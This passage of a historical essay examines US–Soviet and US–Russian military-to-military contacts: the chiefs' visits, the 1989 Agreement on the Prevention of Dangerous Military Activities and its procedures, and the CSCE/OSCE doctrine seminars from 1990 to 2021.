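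Cheney's view changed the most. In the spring of 1989 he expected Gorbachev to fail and be replaced by a leader more hostile to the West, but Bush and his secretary of state disowned that opinion, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. In the autumn of Yazov's visit, Cheney was still saying that the Soviet strategic arsenal was more formidable than before Gorbachev, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Sunny Day In January*. Yazov's tour did better with the public, though, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Defense Chief Scores a Good-Will Victory* treated it as a success. By October 1990, Cheney was more hopeful. He left Moscow with "a very positive impression", Stars and Stripes' *Tour leaves Cheney optimistic about reforms in Soviet Union* (1990) reported, and said that if things continued, the United States might stop regarding the Soviets as adversaries.

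Between those two visits, the Berlin Wall fell, the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed and Germany reunified. These events would probably have changed Cheney's mind even if he had never met Yazov. All three skeptics also had a motive for their skepticism, since they were defending military budgets that Congress was cutting. Crowe complained in 1989 that Congress had cut about 12 percent since 1985.

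Yazov described the order of events fairly when he reminded Cheney that the defensive doctrine had taken Carlucci aback because "there had been no reductions of Soviet forces" at the time. He said the changes were now easy to see. The talks created the working group and seem to have helped American officials interpret those changes, but Gorbachev's decisions did most to alter the estimate of the threat.

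There is less evidence from the Soviet side. Chervov's remark about the scales suggests that the tours corrected some beliefs about Americans. Yazov told reporters that he did not consider the B-2 a challenge and that trust mattered more than any bomber, according to the Department of Defense's *Joint News Conference with U.S. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney* (1989). But he was speaking as a guest and was also trying to defend his budget at home.

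American officials' familiarity with Yazov and Akhromeyev did not make the two men predictable. In August 1991 Yazov helped lead an attempted coup against Gorbachev. Akhromeyev returned from his holiday to assist the plotters and killed himself after the coup failed.

### The rise and collapse of the contacts after 1991

The contacts continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994, about 250 American and 250 Russian soldiers trained together for peacekeeping at Totskoye in Russia. RFE/RL's *When Russian Soldiers Toured U.S. Nuclear Missile Bases* shows commanders of Russia's missile forces entering an American missile base in October 1996. An officer who took part in many such exchanges recalls in The Moscow Times that the US European Command's yearly plan listed about 100 events with Russia in the 2000s. American soldiers marched in Moscow's Victory Day parade in 2010.

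Despite these meetings, Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014. Washington could then punish Russia by withdrawing the contacts. In 2016 Congress prohibited military cooperation with Russia until the defense secretary certified that Russia had ended its occupation of Ukrainian territory and its aggression. Congress later amended the law to clarify that it did not restrict talks on reducing the risk of conflict, according to the Associated Press' *Milley* (2021).

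The exception left a very narrow channel. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, for six hours in Finland on 22 September 2021. Milley said afterwards that only a few top leaders could deal with the Russians, and the heads of the individual services could not. He wanted to consider letting admirals call each other when tension rose at sea, and perhaps letting each side observe the other's exercises.

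Milley gave the most direct argument for getting to know a rival in advance. He said that a "couple of incidents" over the previous two years had led to calls between him and Gerasimov, and that the calls had eased the tension. He thought this would have been impossible if they had not already known each other. He did not identify the incidents, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and he was arguing for more contact. The claim is still plausible, because an officer who receives an alarming call has to decide within minutes whether to believe the caller.

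The United States canceled the European Command's last events with Russia later in 2021, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine. Occasional calls continued. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the command announced that the two countries would resume a high-level military dialogue. It said the purpose was to maintain consistent contact while the parties worked toward peace in Ukraine, but did not say who would lead the talks.

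The choice matters because the two command systems differ. Gerasimov commands all the Russian services. The American chairman has no such authority. As Powell told Yazov in 1989, "I do not command any forces." General Alexus Grynkewich, the head of the European Command, commands American troops near Russia, but he has no exact Russian counterpart and no responsibility for the Pacific or for strategic nuclear weapons. The veteran writing in The Moscow Times expects the revived dialogue to help less than people hope. In his experience, each side mainly learns about the other's capabilities and intentions from these exchanges, and he thinks that is reason enough to hold them.

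## The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities

The chiefs' meetings produced one binding text, this agreement, which their working group drafted. It took effect on 1 January 1990 and extends the approach of the Incidents at Sea Agreement to land forces, air forces and coastal waters. It is careful and detailed, but the two governments seem to have used it very little.

### Officers as negotiators

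A major general led each delegation. According to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, from the Stanford research center CISAC, this was the first time military officers had headed such negotiations. Generals had signed the liaison mission agreements in 1946 and 1947, but the armies were also governing occupied Germany then. A civilian, John Warner, had led the American delegation in the Incidents at Sea talks.

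The simplest explanation is that the two chiefs commissioned the work and the group reported to them. Much of the subject was also technical, such as which radio frequency a lost pilot should use, and officers knew more about it than diplomats. The White House also kept the political stakes low. Its press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, said the pact did not need Senate ratification and was "not intended to augment or substitute any arms control forum", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Sign Accord*.

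*Knitting the Velvet Gauntlet* (Greanias, 2023) traces the American military's growing diplomatic role to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganized the Pentagon and shifted power and incentives within it. The timing fits, since Crowe was chairman of the Joint Chiefs when the act passed. But Greanias mainly studies later American programs in Eastern Europe, and an American law cannot explain why the Soviet General Staff was just as willing to negotiate.

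### Which incidents the agreement covers

Commentators connect the agreement with several episodes. *Warriors as Diplomats*, published in The Christian Science Monitor on the day of the signing, mentioned the downing of the Korean airliner in 1983 and the killing of Major Nicholson in East Germany. Frear (2015), in *Preventing War, Step by Step*, points to the Baltic Sea, where he says American and Soviet warships rammed each other and crews used lasers to temporarily blind airmen. According to *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Kulesa, Frear and Raynova, 2016), the two chiefs wanted above all to deal with military activity close to the other side's territory.

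Most of these episodes fall outside the text. Officials from both countries said at the signing that the agreement was not aimed at cases like the 1983 airliner and dealt only with unintentional acts by the armed forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. The agreement's definitions support this, since none of them covers a Korean airliner or its passengers. In the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), "personnel" are people, military or civilian, who serve in or work for the armed forces, and "equipment" means those forces' ships, aircraft and ground hardware. The armed forces include the Soviet Border Troops and the US Coast Guard, which might well be the first to meet a stray ship or aircraft.

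Article II lists four dangerous military activities:

1. Entering the other country's national territory unintentionally or through force majeure, meaning circumstances beyond the crew's control, such as a storm or an engine failure.
2. Using a laser in a way that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment.
3. Hampering the other side's forces in a Special Caution Area, a region that both governments have designated, in a way that could cause such harm.
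4. Interfering with the other side's command and control networks in a way that could cause such harm.

All four apply only in peacetime and only when the two forces are near each other. The agreement would not have covered Nicholson's death, because he had a Soviet pass to travel in East Germany and so had not strayed onto Soviet territory, and a sentry's rifle shot is not on the list. It would have covered the lasers in the Baltic, and ramming if it happened inside a Special Caution Area. The Incidents at Sea Agreement already dealt with ramming on the high seas.

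The border rule applies only to the "national territory of the other Party", meaning the United States or the Soviet Union. Read literally, it did not cover an American helicopter that strayed from West Germany into East Germany, even though the two armies stood closest together in Germany. If an incident of a kind the agreement covers occurs on an ally's territory, the party concerned has only a right to consult that ally.

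Article II of the agreement requires both governments to take measures to end any incident peacefully, "without resort to the threat or use of force", but Article VIII preserves the right of individual and collective self-defense. Before the signing, Fitzwater described the accord as a pledge not to answer accidental incidents with force. That description left out the self-defense provision. An air defense commander who believes that a stray bomber is attacking may still fire, and the agreement gives him no test for deciding. Instead, it tries to put the two sides in contact before anyone concludes that an attack is under way.

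Article VIII also protects navigation and overflight rights. An agreed statement attached to the text confirms that warships keep the right of innocent passage, which the two countries had disputed in the Black Sea in 1988. A captain who deliberately enters coastal waters under that right therefore does not have to leave just because the host country's radio operator tells him to.

### Lasers and interference with command networks

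The agreement sets stricter rules for lasers than for interference with command and control networks. Both duties arise when forces operate near each other, but they differ at every later stage.

| Stage | Laser | Interference with a command network |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | If the laser could cause harm, the user must attempt to notify the other side and must take safety measures in any case | No duty to give notice |
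| A force thinks it is affected | It must immediately try to make contact and ask the other side to stop | It may inform the other side |
| The other side receives the complaint | If it is using a laser near the place named, it must investigate | Article VI imposes no duty to investigate |
| When it must stop | Its laser could in fact cause harm | It establishes that its own activities are the cause |

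An annex narrows the gap a little with a table of signals and phrases, in which the agreed response to a complaint about interference is to investigate the circumstances and, "as appropriate", end whatever may be causing it. But these additional signals are optional (forces "may" use them), and the article requires a force to stop only after it has found itself responsible.

The agreement does not explain the difference, but secrecy is probably one reason. A crew that reports jamming reveals to its rival that the jamming works, which network it affects, and perhaps how quickly the crew can detect interference. Many commanders would rather switch frequencies and say nothing, which Article VI allows. The force doing the jamming would be equally reluctant to give advance notice, since that would disclose equipment and tactics that depend on surprise. Warning a nearby ship of an imminent laser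 test reveals much less.

The source of interference with a command network is also harder to identify. A laser beam is narrow, so a dazzled pilot can often tell where it came from, but a command network can fail because of the weather, a broken receiver, a friendly transmitter or somebody else's jamming. To raise the matter, the affected force needs only to believe that the other side is responsible, and the other side alone then judges whether it is. Nobody verifies the answer, so a ship that was jamming deliberately could reply that it had found nothing.

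The rule is therefore suited to accidents, such as one fleet unknowingly disrupting another's radio traffic while the two exercise near each other. It gives little protection against what a commander would fear most, an enemy cutting off his orders just before an attack. It also does not cover eavesdropping, because the agreement defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems used to control forces. That definition is broad enough to include an attack on a military computer network, but the rule applies only when the forces are near each other, which would exclude most hackers.

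### A stray aircraft, step by step

Near the end of the Second World War, Soviet troops mistakenly fired on American troops as the two forces approached each other at Torgau on the Elbe. Lieutenant William Robertson had to find a Russian-speaking prisoner of war to tell the Soviets who he was (The Moscow Times, 2026). Annexes 1 and 2 of the 1989 Agreement are meant to make such improvisation unnecessary.

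Suppose an American military transport flying from Alaska drifts toward the Soviet Far East. The agreement requires whichever side knows about the problem to call first. If the crew knows that a storm or a failing engine may carry the plane over the border, it must keep trying to reach Soviet forces. If the crew is lost, it may not know that it has anything to report, so the Soviet personnel who notice must keep calling to warn the crew and find out what has happened. They also recommend a way to avoid crossing, or offer help.

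One side makes the first call on 121.5 or 243.0 MHz, the emergency frequencies that aircraft already use, or on 4125 kHz, which reaches beyond the horizon. The two sides then move to a working frequency, which is 130.0 or 278.0 MHz for the shorter-range radios. According to Milcom Monitoring Post's *Russian-US Procedures for Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (2013), a radio hobbyist's copy of the American procedures, they exchange the phrase "Radio Contact" before changing frequency and use agreed call signs that identify the type of unit rather than the particular unit. An American aircraft is "Ivory Eagle", a Russian ground station is "Zemlya" and a Russian aircraft is "Sedlo".

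If a Soviet fighter comes within sight of an American aircraft, both crews must listen on one of the emergency frequencies. Pilots who share no language use set phrases, either from the agreement's annex or from the international rules for intercepting civil aircraft. If the radio fails, they use visual signals. Under the civil rules, an interceptor rocks its wings to tell the other aircraft to follow. Anyone who still cannot get through must contact other members of their own forces, who then try to resolve the incident through the agreement's other channels.

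Once over Soviet territory, the crew must "take into consideration" any instructions that suit the circumstances, and either leave or fly to a place the Soviets designate. This is weaker than a duty to obey, so it allows for an aircraft that cannot reach its assigned airfield. It also avoids requiring the kind of total obedience to sentries that CIA director William Casey had found unacceptable in the liaison mission talks.

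An agreed statement applies the procedures to an accidental entry whether or not the host country knows how it came about. Soviet commanders therefore could not excuse themselves by saying that nobody had told them the aircraft was lost. The statement is probably the agreement's most useful sentence, since an air defense crew usually does not know how an entry came about. But it does not settle what happens when the host insists that the entry was deliberate, because Article II does not list deliberate entry.

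After landing, the crew must have an opportunity to contact its defense attaché or consul as soon as possible. The host must care for the crew properly, protect the aircraft, help repair it, and help both leave at the earliest opportunity. The text sets no deadline and does not specify whether "protecting" an aircraft rules out inspecting it, which would matter greatly if the aircraft carried secret equipment.

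On 24 November 2015, a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey had an incidents-at-sea agreement with Russia but no counterpart to the 1989 Agreement, and Kulesa and colleagues present the shootdown as a warning about the danger of lacking such mechanisms. Agreed procedures might have helped, but by Turkey's account the pilot had ignored several warnings, so the lack of agreed radio frequencies was not the only problem. Russian aircraft had also repeatedly violated Turkish airspace over the same province the month before. Even under such an agreement, Turkey could have argued that this crossing was deliberate or that it was acting in self-defense.

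### Special Caution Areas

The third activity in Article II depends on Special Caution Areas, which the naval agreement does not have. Either government may propose one in a region where both have forces, and the other may accept or decline. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials gave the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war as an example.

Inside such an area, the two sides' forces must establish and maintain communications, including a link between their task force commanders. They must not hamper each other in ways that could cause harm. The governments can also agree on further measures. Either side can withdraw by sending notice of the date and time the arrangement will end.

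The agreement's rules on lasers, command networks and accidental border crossings apply wherever the forces meet, and only the rule against hampering depends on a designated area. The text does not support Frear's claim that the procedures applied in full only in these areas.

The two governments appear never to have designated a special caution area. Frear found no evidence of any in 2015, and the following year Kulesa and colleagues reported that the areas had not yet been activated. No later designation is publicly known. If that is right, the ban on hampering the other side's forces, one of the agreement's four main provisions, has never applied anywhere.

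Frear attributes this to the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. That explains the 1990s, when American and Russian forces had less reason to confront each other, but not Syria. By the autumn of 2015 both countries were flying combat missions there, a situation very close to what Special Caution Areas were meant for, but they negotiated a separate memorandum instead. Its text remained secret at Russia's insistence. According to Kulesa and colleagues, it is understood to require aircraft to keep a safe distance, to specify radio frequencies, and to set up a communications line on the ground in case other methods fail. In November 2017, according to Russia Matters, officers reportedly also agreed to treat the Euphrates as a dividing line and to give notice before crossing it.

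Public accounts do not explain why the governments did not use the mechanism they already had. One likely reason is that it would have saved them little work, since the 1989 text supplies frequencies and a duty to stay in contact, but officers would still have had to negotiate distances and flight procedures. The Syrian arrangement also covered other countries' aircraft in the American-led coalition, whereas the 1989 Agreement binds only two states. Frear's proposal for Special Caution Areas in the Baltic has the same difficulty, since Russia, Sweden, Finland and every NATO member would need to take part.

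### The attaché route and the Joint Military Commission

Radio calls are for the people in danger, and the two militaries report incidents afterwards through defense attachés, the officers who represent their armed forces at an embassy. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs reports to the Soviet attaché in Washington, and the chief of the General Staff reports to the American attaché in Moscow. The Incidents at Sea Agreement uses naval attachés in much the same way, but under the 1989 agreement the messages come from each country's most senior officer because it covers all the services.

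Article IX creates a Joint Military Commission, which must meet at least once a year. It considers whether both sides are complying, how to make their forces safer and how to improve the agreement. It can also discuss a proposed Special Caution Area at either side's request. According to Raynova, the commission was to examine documents or other evidence that either side submitted about encounters, much as the two sides do in the naval reviews.

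Accounts conflict on how often the agreement's commission met. In *Contact Lenses*, Zisk (1997) names regular annual and semi-annual meetings between senior officers and defense officials as the agreement's one lasting success. Kulesa and colleagues (2016), who interviewed officials and experts, report that according to available information the commission had met only twice since 1989. They call the agreement "relatively underused".

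Both accounts may be accurate if they refer to different kinds of meetings. Zisk does not say that every meeting was a formal session of the commission. She writes that a 1993 memorandum on defense cooperation opened the meetings to officers of various ranks and added a working group to plan joint activities. By 1997 the two militaries had scheduled more than 100 events for the year. The commission may have met a couple of times before this larger program replaced it, in which case the agreement would still deserve some credit for starting the habit of meeting. Zisk was closer to the events, but she was arguing for military contacts and does not list the meeting dates.

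Zisk's best example is a meeting in Moscow in June 1992. American aircraft had been violating Cuban airspace during operations to deal with Haitian refugees. Officers of the Russian General Staff raised this privately with US Air Force officers, and an American observer said the two sides settled it "with a minimum of fanfare". The observer is anonymous and Zisk does not describe the settlement, so the example is suggestive at best. The 1989 Agreement's border rule also does not cover Cuba, which makes this an odd success for the Agreement. The Russians evidently used the meeting because the right Americans were there.

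The laser rule had a more mixed record. Zisk mentions a then-recent claim that a Russian naval vessel might have temporarily blinded an American pilot with a laser. She does not say whether anyone used the agreement's procedures to complain.

The Joint Military Commission proved weak once the contacts of the 1990s ended. According to PBS, the Pentagon cut off most military contacts with Moscow in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and sent forces into eastern Ukraine. The annual naval review still met in June 2015 and June 2016. There is no sign that the commission also kept meeting, although its agreement was equally binding and also called for yearly meetings.

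Part of the explanation is probably that American and Soviet ships met often, while their armies rarely came near each other's national territory. It may also have mattered that officers who would go back to sea ran the naval reviews, while responsibility for the 1989 Agreement lay with the chiefs of staff, who had many other concerns and changed jobs every few years. Crowe and Akhromeyev, who conceived the agreement, had both left their posts before it took effect.

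### Similar agreements and present status

Few other countries copied the agreement. By 2016, only three NATO members besides the United States had one with Russia, while a dozen had incidents-at-sea agreements. According to Kulesa and colleagues, Canada signed with the Soviet Union shortly before it collapsed, Greece with Russia in 1993, and the Czech Republic with Russia in October 2001. The Czech Republic has neither a coast nor a border with Russia, so its agreement can have had little practical use.

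Restrictions on lasers spread further than the agreement did. Raynova notes that the American, British and German incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow contain no such rule, but the later ones forbid ships to use lasers in ways that could harm the other side's crews or equipment. A navy could thus gain this protection without a second agreement.

Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations. McNeill's *Military-to-Military Arrangements for the Prevention of U.S.-Russian Conflict* (1994) describes such arrangements as in force with Moscow, and Russia Matters still listed the 1989 Agreement as in force in January 2020. Either side can end it with six months' written notice, and neither is publicly known to have given notice.

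The U.S. Navy issued versions of its instructions in 1995, 1998 and 2008. The 2008 version clarified that the laser restrictions bind American personnel even under NATO command, but not the forces of other allies, as Kulesa and colleagues explain. The Navy substantially revised the instructions in April 2021. They now run to 28 pages and separate the Navy's own procedures from messages that go through the chairman, the attachés or the State Department.

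So the American fleet, at least, had up-to-date orders on the agreement ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is less certain whether the pilots and ground troops who might need the frequencies know them. In 2016, Kulesa and colleagues' first recommendation was that governments make sure their armed forces know and apply the rules they have signed.

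## The Vienna seminar on military doctrine of 1990 and its successors

The 1989 Agreement gave soldiers a way to talk when they met by accident, but it did not help either side understand why the other kept so many tanks in Central Europe or how it meant to use them. American and Soviet military chiefs had begun discussing those questions with each other. From 16 January to 5 February 1990, senior officers from all 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) discussed them in Vienna. The CSCE had produced the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, and its members included countries from both alliances and neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland.

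Diplomats from the same states had been negotiating new confidence-building measures in Vienna since March 1989, and officials of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had been calling for talks on doctrine. The American government thought the timing was good. In a statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), the White House said that the people leading the changes in Eastern Europe often cited CSCE principles, which made the CSCE a natural place for military experts to discuss "national military policies, forces, and budgets".

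### One term with two meanings

The two alliances meant different things by "military doctrine", as Kipp explained to Soviet and Eastern European analysts in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization* (1990). For the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, doctrine was the set of basic principles that guide forces in action, so a manual on how a division defends a river would count. Soviet writers meant the state's accepted views on what a future war would be about, how to prepare for it and how to fight it.

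Soviet doctrine had two parts. The Communist Party controlled the political part, which covered who the enemy was, how likely war was and what burden society should carry. The military-technical part dealt with the fighting itself, and only this part resembled what Americans called doctrine.

The difference became important on 29 May 1987, when the Warsaw Pact declared its doctrine "strictly defensive". That July Yazov put the prevention of war first in his own definition of doctrine. A Soviet general could sincerely call the political part of doctrine defensive, whatever his staff's war plans contained, but an American who looked for doctrine in those plans would conclude that he was lying.

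Some Western analysts dismissed the declaration as propaganda, and others waited hopefully to see whether the forces would change. Kipp also describes a proposal by the analyst Peer Lange to stop arguing over Soviet categories and compare threat assessments instead. Each side would say what it feared and why, so the other could challenge the reasoning. This looks like the better starting point, because the two sides would not have to agree on a definition first.

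Western doubts had a basis in experience, since Soviet forces had achieved surprise in Czechoslovakia in 1968 and in Afghanistan in 1979. In the mid-1970s, lecturers at the Soviet General Staff Academy taught that a large offensive should open with surprise air strikes on enemy airfields, targeting aircraft that carried nuclear weapons first. But Kipp thinks that Western governments, acutely aware of their own vulnerability, often exaggerated the threat.

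Two Czechoslovak reserve colonels, Sládeček and Štěpánek, later supported the doubters. In *Vojenská strategie* (1992), they write that Soviet strategy remained offensive until the Warsaw Pact ended, and that the Pact's armies practiced almost nothing else. They recall a 1961 staff exercise in Prague at which the Soviet general Antonov told an officer playing a front commander that two sources had confirmed the enemy would launch a nuclear attack within twenty minutes. The officer ordered his own nuclear strike first. Antonov replied that this made the officer the aggressor, since "we" had promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

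The formal Soviet promise dates from 1982, so Antonov may have meant an earlier declaration, or the colonels may have misremembered his words. They also wrote when Czechoslovak officers had good reason to distance themselves from Moscow. But they were describing their own army's training, on which they are better witnesses than any Western analyst.

### What the chiefs said

Powell gave the first American presentation, and Moiseyev and his Czechoslovak counterpart also spoke. Sládeček and Štěpánek published extracts from four Western speeches, which show how NATO's members presented themselves.

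Powell began by saying that after 1945 Americans had to choose between returning to isolation and accepting a worldwide role that fitted badly with their democratic tradition. They chose the worldwide role, he said, and organized their forces to deter aggression. Like Admiral Trost a few months earlier, he said the United States needed its navy because it had allies and trade overseas. But he told the audience, mostly army officers, that a navy cannot seize territory or win a war by itself.

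Powell then defended the parts of NATO strategy that looked most threatening from the East. Under "flexible response", the alliance kept a range of options, from conventional to nuclear, to stop an attack and restore the previous borders. It also planned to strike the later waves of an attacking army, because it was too outnumbered to hold off fresh armored forces. He said that NATO could not defend an offensive strategy morally or politically, and that American troops would stay in Europe only as long as governments and publics there wanted them.

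Chervov had defended Soviet counterattacks in much the same way in 1988. Officers on both sides justified the ability to strike deep into the other's territory as a defensive necessity, but had trouble believing the same argument when the other side made it.

The European speakers were blunter about the Warsaw Pact. General Richard Vincent of Britain said that no country should base its security on endangering others. He welcomed the recent Soviet cuts but thought the remaining forces still far exceeded what defense required. Admiral Dieter Wellershoff of West Germany called the Pact's capacity for a surprise conventional offensive his country's central security problem. He wanted to prevent conventional war as well as nuclear war because either could destroy West Germany.

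General Maurice Schmitt described a separate French strategy, in which a weaker country deters a stronger one. France would threaten an attacker with more nuclear damage at home than a victory over France was worth. Its conventional forces would deal with small threats and stop an enemy from getting around the nuclear deterrent.

### Comparing doctrine with forces

The CSCE states had agreed to discuss doctrine in relation to the posture, structure and activities of conventional forces in Europe. This allowed officers to ask about things they could see, such as why an army that said it would only defend kept its tanks near the border, and what it practised in its exercises.

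In *Multinational Security Cooperation and Military Doctrines in the OSCE Area*, based on his talk at a later seminar, Müller (2001) describes what comparing a state's doctrine with its forces can reveal. Neighbors will suspect deception if a state has a defensive doctrine but offensive forces. A state with an aggressive doctrine but weak forces is probably bluffing, and its neighbors should ask what it is afraid of. Müller suggests that patient, discreet diplomacy can sometimes ease that fear.

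Vincent and Wellershoff were applying the first test to the Warsaw Pact, and figures that Sládeček and Štěpánek added to Schmitt's speech show why. France had 290,000 soldiers in its land forces, 1,300 tanks and 450 combat aircraft. Czechoslovakia had 200,000 troops and 407 combat aircraft but 4,585 tanks, about three and a half times as many as France.

On 17 November 1990, the CSCE states adopted the *Vienna Document 1990*, a set of measures that regularly gave every member such facts. Several of the measures directly concern doctrine.

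| What a government might say | What others could check | How the document helped |
|---|---|---|
| "Our forces are organized for defense" | Where units are based and what they own | A yearly report on units down to brigade or regiment, with their locations, troop strength and major weapons |
| "We are not building up" | New weapons | Yearly plans showing how far new equipment would add to the old or replace it |
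| "We are spending less" | Military budgets | Itemized figures within two months of approval, and two months for others to ask questions |
| "Our exercises are defensive" | Size, purpose and participants | Notice 42 days ahead for exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| "That movement is harmless" | Unusual activity outside normal bases | An explanation within 48 hours of a request, then a meeting within another 48 hours if the other state asks for one |

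Governments promised to "make every effort" to answer questions about their budgets fully and promptly. This was an improvement on the Pentagon talks of 1989, when Cheney had only Yazov's word for the low Soviet figure. A state could still report a false figure, but it would now have to repeat it every year, in a standard format, to more than thirty governments that could compare it with the reported forces.

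The figures could not settle every argument about intentions. For instance, the yearly report includes armored vehicles that carry bridges, which an army needs to keep an invasion moving across rivers, but also to counterattack. Müller adds that peace enforcement missions later complicated the matter, because they require mobile, heavily armed troops who can deploy far from home, and such troops look much like an invasion force.

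One exception to the notice rule later caused trouble. If commanders ordered an exercise without warning their own troops, the government had to notify other states only when the exercise began, instead of 42 days ahead. The exception makes sense, since an army cannot test its readiness if everyone knows the date. But it leaves other states without advance notice in the cases where they most fear a surprise.

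### What the seminar changed

The clearest result was another seminar. The Vienna Document records that the participants were "encouraged" by their discussions and planned to meet again in the spring of 1991. They met instead from 8 to 18 October 1991, according to the CSCE document adopted in 1992. By then the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and Yazov was under arrest for his part in the August coup.

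The first seminar's contribution to the Vienna Document itself is harder to judge. Negotiations had started ten months before the officers met, and many of the document's measures built on those the same states had agreed in Stockholm in 1986. The exchange of budgets was closely related to the seminar's subject, so three weeks of open discussion may have made it easier to accept.

The participants' praise is not much help in judging the seminar's effects. Four members of the British Parliament asked what the seminar meant for defense, according to *Military doctrines seminar* in Hansard, the official record. The minister, Archie Hamilton, called it an "important and useful opportunity to exchange views" but named no consequence for British forces or plans.

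As with the chiefs' meetings, other events explain the drop in tension much better than the seminar does. The revolutions in Eastern Europe began before the seminar, and in February and March 1990 Moscow agreed to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, whose new leaders wanted them out. Those withdrawals reduced the danger of surprise attack that Wellershoff had described. He could learn from a speech in Vienna that Soviet intentions had changed, but withdrawing Soviet divisions made an attack harder whatever those intentions were.

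The seminar did have some effect on Eastern European officers. Sládeček and Štěpánek reprinted the speeches because, until recently, Czechoslovak accounts of Western strategy had to be distorted for political reasons. Their readers could now see how Western military chiefs explained their own strategy. This improved readers' understanding, but it also depended on the revolution, since the old government would hardly have let a military journal print such an article.

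### The later seminars

The CSCE created a permanent Forum for Security Co-operation in 1992 and became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) after a summit in December 1994. Later versions of the Vienna Document encouraged members to hold periodic doctrine seminars, which the Forum has organized roughly every five years.

| Seminar | Reported attendance | Main subjects |
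|---|---|---|
| 16 January–5 February 1990 | 35 states | Doctrine and conventional forces in Europe |
| 8–18 October 1991 | – | The same, building on the first |
| 26–28 January 1998 | About 350 people from 54 states | Post–Cold War security, international cooperation, military reform |
| 11–13 June 2001 | – | Doctrines and defense policies in the OSCE area |
| February 2006 | About 300 people, 55 states | Strategy, technology, counterterrorism, openness about exercises |
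| 24–25 May 2011 | – | New threats and technology, and their effect on doctrine |
| 16–17 February 2016 | – | The security situation, changes in doctrine, arms control |
| 9–10 February 2021, online | About 300 people | Deterrence, competition short of war, cooperation, crisis response |

The 1998 meeting shows how the seminars worked when relations were good. The OSCE reported that more than 30 chiefs of staff led their delegations, and one delegation spoke of "an era of partnership". Russian and NATO troops were serving together as peacekeepers in Bosnia at the time. Much of the discussion dealt with reforming armies for new tasks, and few participants had reason to suspect another of planning an attack.

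The meetings also became much shorter, falling from three weeks in 1990 to two days in 2011 and 2016, even though more states took part. Main speakers had up to 15 minutes, and speakers from the floor had five minutes in 2011 and three in 2016 (OSCE 2011; OSCE 2016). The organizers asked delegations not to read prepared statements, evidently to encourage discussion, but three minutes left very little time to press a general on his answer.

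### 2006: a warning that others understood

Russia requested the 2006 seminar and used it to criticize NATO. According to AFP's *Discord At East West Military Doctrine Seminar* (2006), General Alexander Skvortsov, the deputy chief of staff, said the treaty on conventional forces in Europe had "lost all its value" after NATO's two eastward expansions and that Russia would have to rely on its own efforts for defense. Western governments were pressing Russia to withdraw its troops from breakaway regions of Georgia and Moldova under the same treaty.

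Skvortsov accurately described where Russian policy was heading. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and invaded Georgia in 2008. The seminar had therefore worked as a way of explaining a position. It did not bring the two sides closer, because they wanted different things. Western governments could understand Russia's objection to NATO's growth without accepting that Moscow should decide who joined.

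The 2011 seminar was friendlier. A Russian panelist said that his country would gladly help to update the Vienna Document "on a more balanced basis", and Ukraine said that it did not want to join any alliance. General Markus Bentler of Germany was confident that there was no need to prepare for a traditional war in Central Europe in the near future. Russia seized Crimea less than three years later, and the two days of courteous discussion among senior officers had given no useful warning of it.

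### 2016 and 2021: explanation after trust had gone

By the next seminar, many regular contacts between senior officers had stopped. General Tom Middendorp, the Dutch chief of defense, admitted in his opening speech that he had hesitated to come, wondering "why bother". He complained mainly about large Russian exercises, some with tens of thousands of troops, that began without warning. At best, other governments received notice when an exercise started, a gap the states had left in 1990. Middendorp said NATO had responded to the Russian exercises by tripling the number of its own war games.

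The summary does not name speakers when it describes the discussion, but it follows the order of the agenda, so the attributions here are inferred from that order. General Ben Hodges, who commanded the US Army in Europe, said that Russia had invaded two neighbors and that the United States announced its exercises months ahead. General Tretyak, an adviser to the Russian chief of staff, said that Russian doctrine had not changed in recent years, although Moscow had issued a revised version in December 2014. He said that the threat from NATO forces near Russia's borders and from American missile defenses had changed. He described the fighting in Ukraine as an internal conflict that Russia was trying to help resolve.

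The moderator said that the audience had heard two competing narratives. One delegation, evidently Ukraine's, objected that the only narrative was of one country breaking its commitments and sending troops and weapons into another. The seminar's real difficulty was that Tretyak was denying his own government's part in a war. A discussion of doctrine can hardly reassure anyone when one side will not acknowledge what its troops are doing. In 1990 the officers had mostly disagreed about what forces were for, but they had accepted that the forces existed.

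The questions at least drew clear answers. When a delegate asked why Russia would not work on updating the Vienna Document, Tretyak said that the conditions did not exist while NATO was approaching Russia's borders. Asked about returning to the treaty on conventional forces, he said that it was possible in theory but unnecessary. The other participants could not change Russia's mind, but they learned that the gap on surprise exercises would remain open for the time being and could plan for it.

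Routine checks held up somewhat better than the talks. In 2015 Dutch inspectors visited southwestern Russia along the Ukrainian border, and Russian inspectors visited Estonia. Middendorp put the yearly average across the OSCE at 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits. An inspector can report what is at a base even if he does not trust his hosts. But in the same objection, Ukraine complained that Russia was denying access to the border, where the fighting made checks most important.

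Several participants thought the seminars should be more frequent. General Othmar Commenda, the Austrian chief of staff, questioned the five-year interval and stressed the value of private talks between delegations. His argument is reasonable, since the useful conversations may well have happened outside the formal sessions. Austria hosted follow-up dialogues in 2017 and 2019, according to the OSCE (2021) summary of the next seminar.

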